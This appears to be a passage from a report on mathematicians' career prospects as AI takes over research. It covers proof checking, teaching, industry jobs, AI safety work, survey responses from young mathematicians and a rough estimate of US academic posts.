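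One young researcher who answered the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues has noticed a mild version of this. AI's suggestions keep the research moving, but the researcher has missed some obvious observations that it didn't suggest. With five ideas already there to consider, the researcher finds "it's hard to keep looking for a 6th".

It's unclear how many people this work would employ. In August OpenAI invited about 40 people, including top mathematicians, to discuss what would be left for them to do. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at the company, described several possibilities, according to The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession*. Mathematics might become like software engineering, with AI helping hundreds of people work on one problem, or like running a museum, with people choosing among AI's discoveries. The first would need many mathematicians and the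 second very few. Most of the solutions OpenAI published in October took a single prompt each, which looks closer to the second possibility.

The best mathematicians might not get these jobs either. In chess, skill at working with an engine had little to do with skill at ordinary chess. AI companies already pay a few experts, such as Levent Alpöge at Anthropic, to direct their models. But choosing problems has always been part of a professor's job, and nobody seems to have offered to pay for it separately.

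### Checking and formalizing

In February, OpenAI did not know which of its solutions to the First Proof problems were correct, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Bessis. Academics checked them without pay. Litt found only one credible formal solution to any of the problems, and a person, Tom de Groot, had put a lot of manual work into it. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade answers to a later set of First Proof problems, and that seven of the ten problems got a passing grade across four AI systems.

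By November, Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came with its own formal version, and volunteers confirmed it in a day. People checking a formal proof no longer have to read the whole argument, but they do have to make sure that the code states the right theorem. This still requires an expert, but it won't for long. Langley likewise needed Katherine Johnson and others to check the electronic computer's figures only until people trusted the machine.

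Etingof and Gerovitch propose a "big cleanup" of the large backlog of older mathematics, in which mathematicians would use AI to find errors and gaps, reconcile conflicting conventions and identify results that people had discovered more than once under different names. This could occupy many people if they did it by hand, but with AI even a huge cleanup might not take many. According to DeepTech, a team of four has already used AI to write several million lines of Lean that verify the proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

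Some young mathematicians already dislike checking. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had been asked by several professors to check AI-generated proofs and found the requests insulting, because they turned a collaborator into a "machine checker".

### Teaching

Teaching is the only one of these roles in which thousands of mathematicians already earn a living. Baker believes the best teachers will still be people who devote their lives to mathematics, and expects good teaching to matter more in hiring than it has so far.

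AI can already explain standard material well, but there is good evidence that teaching jobs won't disappear in the next few years. Etingof and Gerovitch note that universities still teach in person, even though students have long had excellent textbooks and lectures online, and more recently AI tutors. People are social, and universities don't simply choose the cheapest way to deliver information.

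It is weaker evidence that research mathematicians will keep teaching jobs. A first-year calculus course does not require someone who can prove new theorems, so a university could hire people with less training and pay them less. AI can also save professors time. Baker uses it to prepare teaching notes and proofread exams. A university might let professors spend the saved time on students, or ask them to teach more courses.

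Some professors have already handed part of their teaching to AI. One respondent to the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues had often noticed professors referring students to AI when the students had asked for a person's help. Doctoral supervision is among the most personal kinds of university teaching, so if professors are willing to hand over parts of it, they could well do the same with introductory courses.

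The number of jobs also depends on how many students choose mathematics. Another respondent's only argument for recommending a mathematics degree to a high-school student was that no other degree seemed safer from AI.

### Applied work in industry

Etingof and Gerovitch write that people with mathematics doctorates who leave academia have historically had excellent job prospects because they can think analytically. In 1996, when academic jobs were scarce, more than a quarter of new doctorates employed in the United States worked in business and industry.

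This was easier to rely on when few machines could reason well. Many employers wanted a clever person who could write code and learn quickly, rather than an expert on a branch of geometry, and AI now offers some of the same abilities. The American payroll data on young software developers suggest that beginners in such jobs may have the most trouble. Jobs that combine mathematics with knowledge of another field are probably safer. One applied mathematician in the survey was comfortable betting that AI would not replace people who understand several disciplines and can combine them in new ways.

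A job in industry can replace a mathematician's academic salary, but it usually has little to do with what they studied for ten years. Someone who became a mathematician to prove theorems would be starting a new career.

### AI companies and safety research

Jacob Tsimerman, the best-known mathematician to have moved to an AI company, joined OpenAI to work on safety. He considers safety the most important issue of our time and a machine-learning laboratory the best place to work on it (Nichols 2026, *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*).

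In September Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. He had already written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*. He had also stopped accepting graduate students who weren't engaging with AI, because he wasn't sure what future mathematics had. He wants to use the formal language and verification methods of mathematics to evaluate AI and understand its decisions. The institute will skip academic peer review so that it can publish new ideas as fast as possible, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*.

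Tsimerman is on leave from the University of Toronto, so he can presumably go back, but a new graduate who takes the same kind of job has no professorship to return to. Ken Ono was also famous before he moved to Axiom Math, which promises "a mathematical renaissance", according to Boston Review.

It's also uncertain how long AI companies will want mathematicians to work on mathematics. Drew Sutherland of MIT told The Washington Post that some companies had chosen mathematics as a proxy for almost anything requiring a lot of intelligence. Bessis was puzzled that start-ups in this area were rumored to be raising hundreds of millions of dollars, because so few customers would pay for pure mathematics. He concluded that investors wanted a company that could say it had "solved" mathematics, as DeepMind did with chess and Go. If so, the companies will have less reason to hire mathematicians once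 AI has settled the famous problems.

Safety research doesn't depend on this, and it could grow for as long as people worry about AI. Some mathematicians would find it more worthwhile than their old work, and one survey respondent was considering the move for that reason. But much of safety research is a different subject from mathematics, and it would suit people who care about the danger better than people who simply miss proving theorems.

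### Fernando Borretti's objection

The blogger Fernando Borretti regards most of these proposals as wishful thinking. The day after OpenAI announced ten solutions in August, he listed in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* the ways people would persuade themselves that nothing had to change, such as by supposing that mathematicians would direct the AI systems. He expected AI to prove each of these ideas wrong. His argument isn't specific to mathematics, and he invites readers to substitute botany.

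Boaz Barak is far more hopeful about the profession but agrees about what AI will be able to do. He writes in *Math after AI* that anyone who thinks AI is inherently incapable of posing problems, writing exposition or building theories is "bound to be disappointed".

AI now writes formal proofs on an enormous scale, so events since August have supported Borretti on that point, but not yet on exposition. It is harder to judge whether AI or mathematicians are better at choosing problems, because mathematicians disagree about which problems are good.

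Most of the replies do not depend on AI being bad at anything. Etingof and Gerovitch accept that AI may eventually choose questions better than people do, but say that mathematics is supposed to expand human knowledge, and that only people can keep it part of human culture. Aougab goes further in *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) and calls mathematics a human practice by definition. He argues that people can't achieve the purpose of mathematics, whatever they think it is, unless they have the chance to study and think about mathematics. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands doesn't become part of the literature.

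These are good reasons to want some people to understand mathematics, but they don't determine how many people to employ for that purpose. A university president could accept all of these reasons and still decide that 20 professors are enough. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to what mathematics does for society. AI could cut faculty posts while making that social function more important than ever, or it could leave the posts in place while eroding the function. The replies to Borretti mostly defend the function.

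Etingof and Gerovitch make one argument directly about paying people. They argue that society should maintain a reserve of mathematicians, much as it maintains a fire department, because nobody can predict which expertise will be needed, and expertise takes years to develop and is lost if people don't use it. This would justify public funding for mathematicians even if AI did all the research.

Keeping a reserve of mathematicians also addresses the worst case that Litt described at OpenAI's August meeting, in which mathematical expertise disappears because there is so little incentive to keep experts. Litt thinks this outcome is unlikely but wants mathematicians to act now. However, a reserve could be much smaller than today's profession. A city decides how many firefighters to employ partly from the number of fires it expects, and nobody has made a similar estimate for mathematics.

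Borretti's argument is weaker against teaching if people continue to prefer learning from a person, as Kontorovich expects. But they would have to prefer it enough that students, or whoever pays for them, would cover the extra cost of a human teacher.

### Whether mathematicians want the work

Brandenberger and colleagues asked young mathematicians whether they would still want a career in mathematics if proof digestion became "the main creative task of human mathematicians". Their examples of digestion included giving talks, writing surveys and contributing to textbooks. DeepTech reports that more than half of the 265 respondents said they would rather leave the profession.

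This is surprising at first, because someone who loves understanding might be expected to enjoy digestion. DeepTech reports that when respondents were asked for their favorite aspects of mathematics, they most often chose understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with problem-solving third.

The written answers suggest why many do not. One respondent compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. You can cross it and be sure every plank is solid, but you have never touched the rock in the valley, so you don't know why the bridge had to be there. For this person, understanding comes from the dead ends on the way to a proof, and reading someone else's finished proof doesn't replace that.

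Arpan Sadhukhan, a postdoc in India, makes a similar point in Proofs and Prompts' *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (2026). He enjoys discovering an idea even when others already know it, but is even happier when it seems new. He has relied heavily on AI for a few of his papers and says the experience was different.

Other respondents distrust the people who recommend the work. One thinks tenured mathematicians are leading the discussion, and finds it hard to imagine anybody funding digestion on a large scale. Another asked Brandenberger and colleagues not to use the word "digestion", saying that AI companies had introduced it.

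A minority of mathematicians would be content if AI took over the search for new results. One was fairly relaxed about the prospect, because "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine". Another expects that people will still want to be mathematicians if AI solves every concrete problem, but that they will be "a different crowd". That seems plausible, because although many of today's graduate students would find digesting AI's results second best, students who like explaining things could choose it as a vocation. Some of them might never have considered mathematics before.

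### A rough count of the posts

Nobody has counted how many posts these roles could provide. As a rough estimate for the United States, if doctoral departments still have about 6,100 faculty, as in the mid-1990s, and each stays for 30 years, about 200 posts open each year, enough for one in ten of the 2,000 new graduates.

In the high case, universities replace everyone who leaves. In the low case, they stop paying for research and double each professor's teaching load, so they need only half as many professors.

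For digestion and checking, the estimate counts only money from the Simons program. It assumes that the foundation spends the $15 million over three years and that a postdoc costs $100,000 a year. In the high case, all of the money funds two-year postdocs, and in the low case only a fifth does.

The figures for AI companies and safety institutes are guesses, since nobody has published a count. They range from 100 to 1,000 ten-year posts for research mathematicians.

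| | Posts at any time, low | Posts at any time, high | Openings a year, low | Openings a year, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University departments | 3,050 | 6,100 | 100 | 200 |
| Digesting and checking | 10 | 50 | 5 | 25 |
| AI companies and safety | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 3,160 | 7,150 | 115 | 325 |

About one new graduate in 17 would get one of these posts in the low case, and about one in six in the high case. The table leaves out colleges without doctoral programs, which employ many mathematicians as teachers. It also leaves out ordinary industry. If the 1996 share still held, industry would hire up to about 540 new PhDs a year, more than everything in the table combined.

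The number of graduates may also fall. The United States lost about 200 mathematics PhD places this year because of cuts to graduate programs, according to Boston Review. If those places don't return, in five or six years roughly a tenth fewer graduates will be competing for posts.

If universities halved their posts, 3,050 would disappear. The new roles would replace 110 to 1,050 of them (roughly 4 to 34 percent). Nearly all of the difference between the low and high figures comes from the guess about AI companies, so a reliable count of the mathematicians they employ would improve the estimate more than anything else.

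Digestion could employ many more people if somebody paid for it. Paying all 3,050 mathematicians $100,000 each to explain proofs full time would cost about $305 million a year. That is about 60 times what the Simons program would spend each year, but less than a tenth of the $4–5 billion that Noah Smith estimates American academic mathematicians earn.

The low case is also worse for new graduates than the table shows, because the 100 university openings a year would come only after the departments had finished shrinking. If universities dismissed nobody and stopped replacing the 200 people who leave each year, they would need about 15 years to halve the number of posts. Someone who finished a doctorate at 28, just as hiring stopped, would be about 43 when it resumed.
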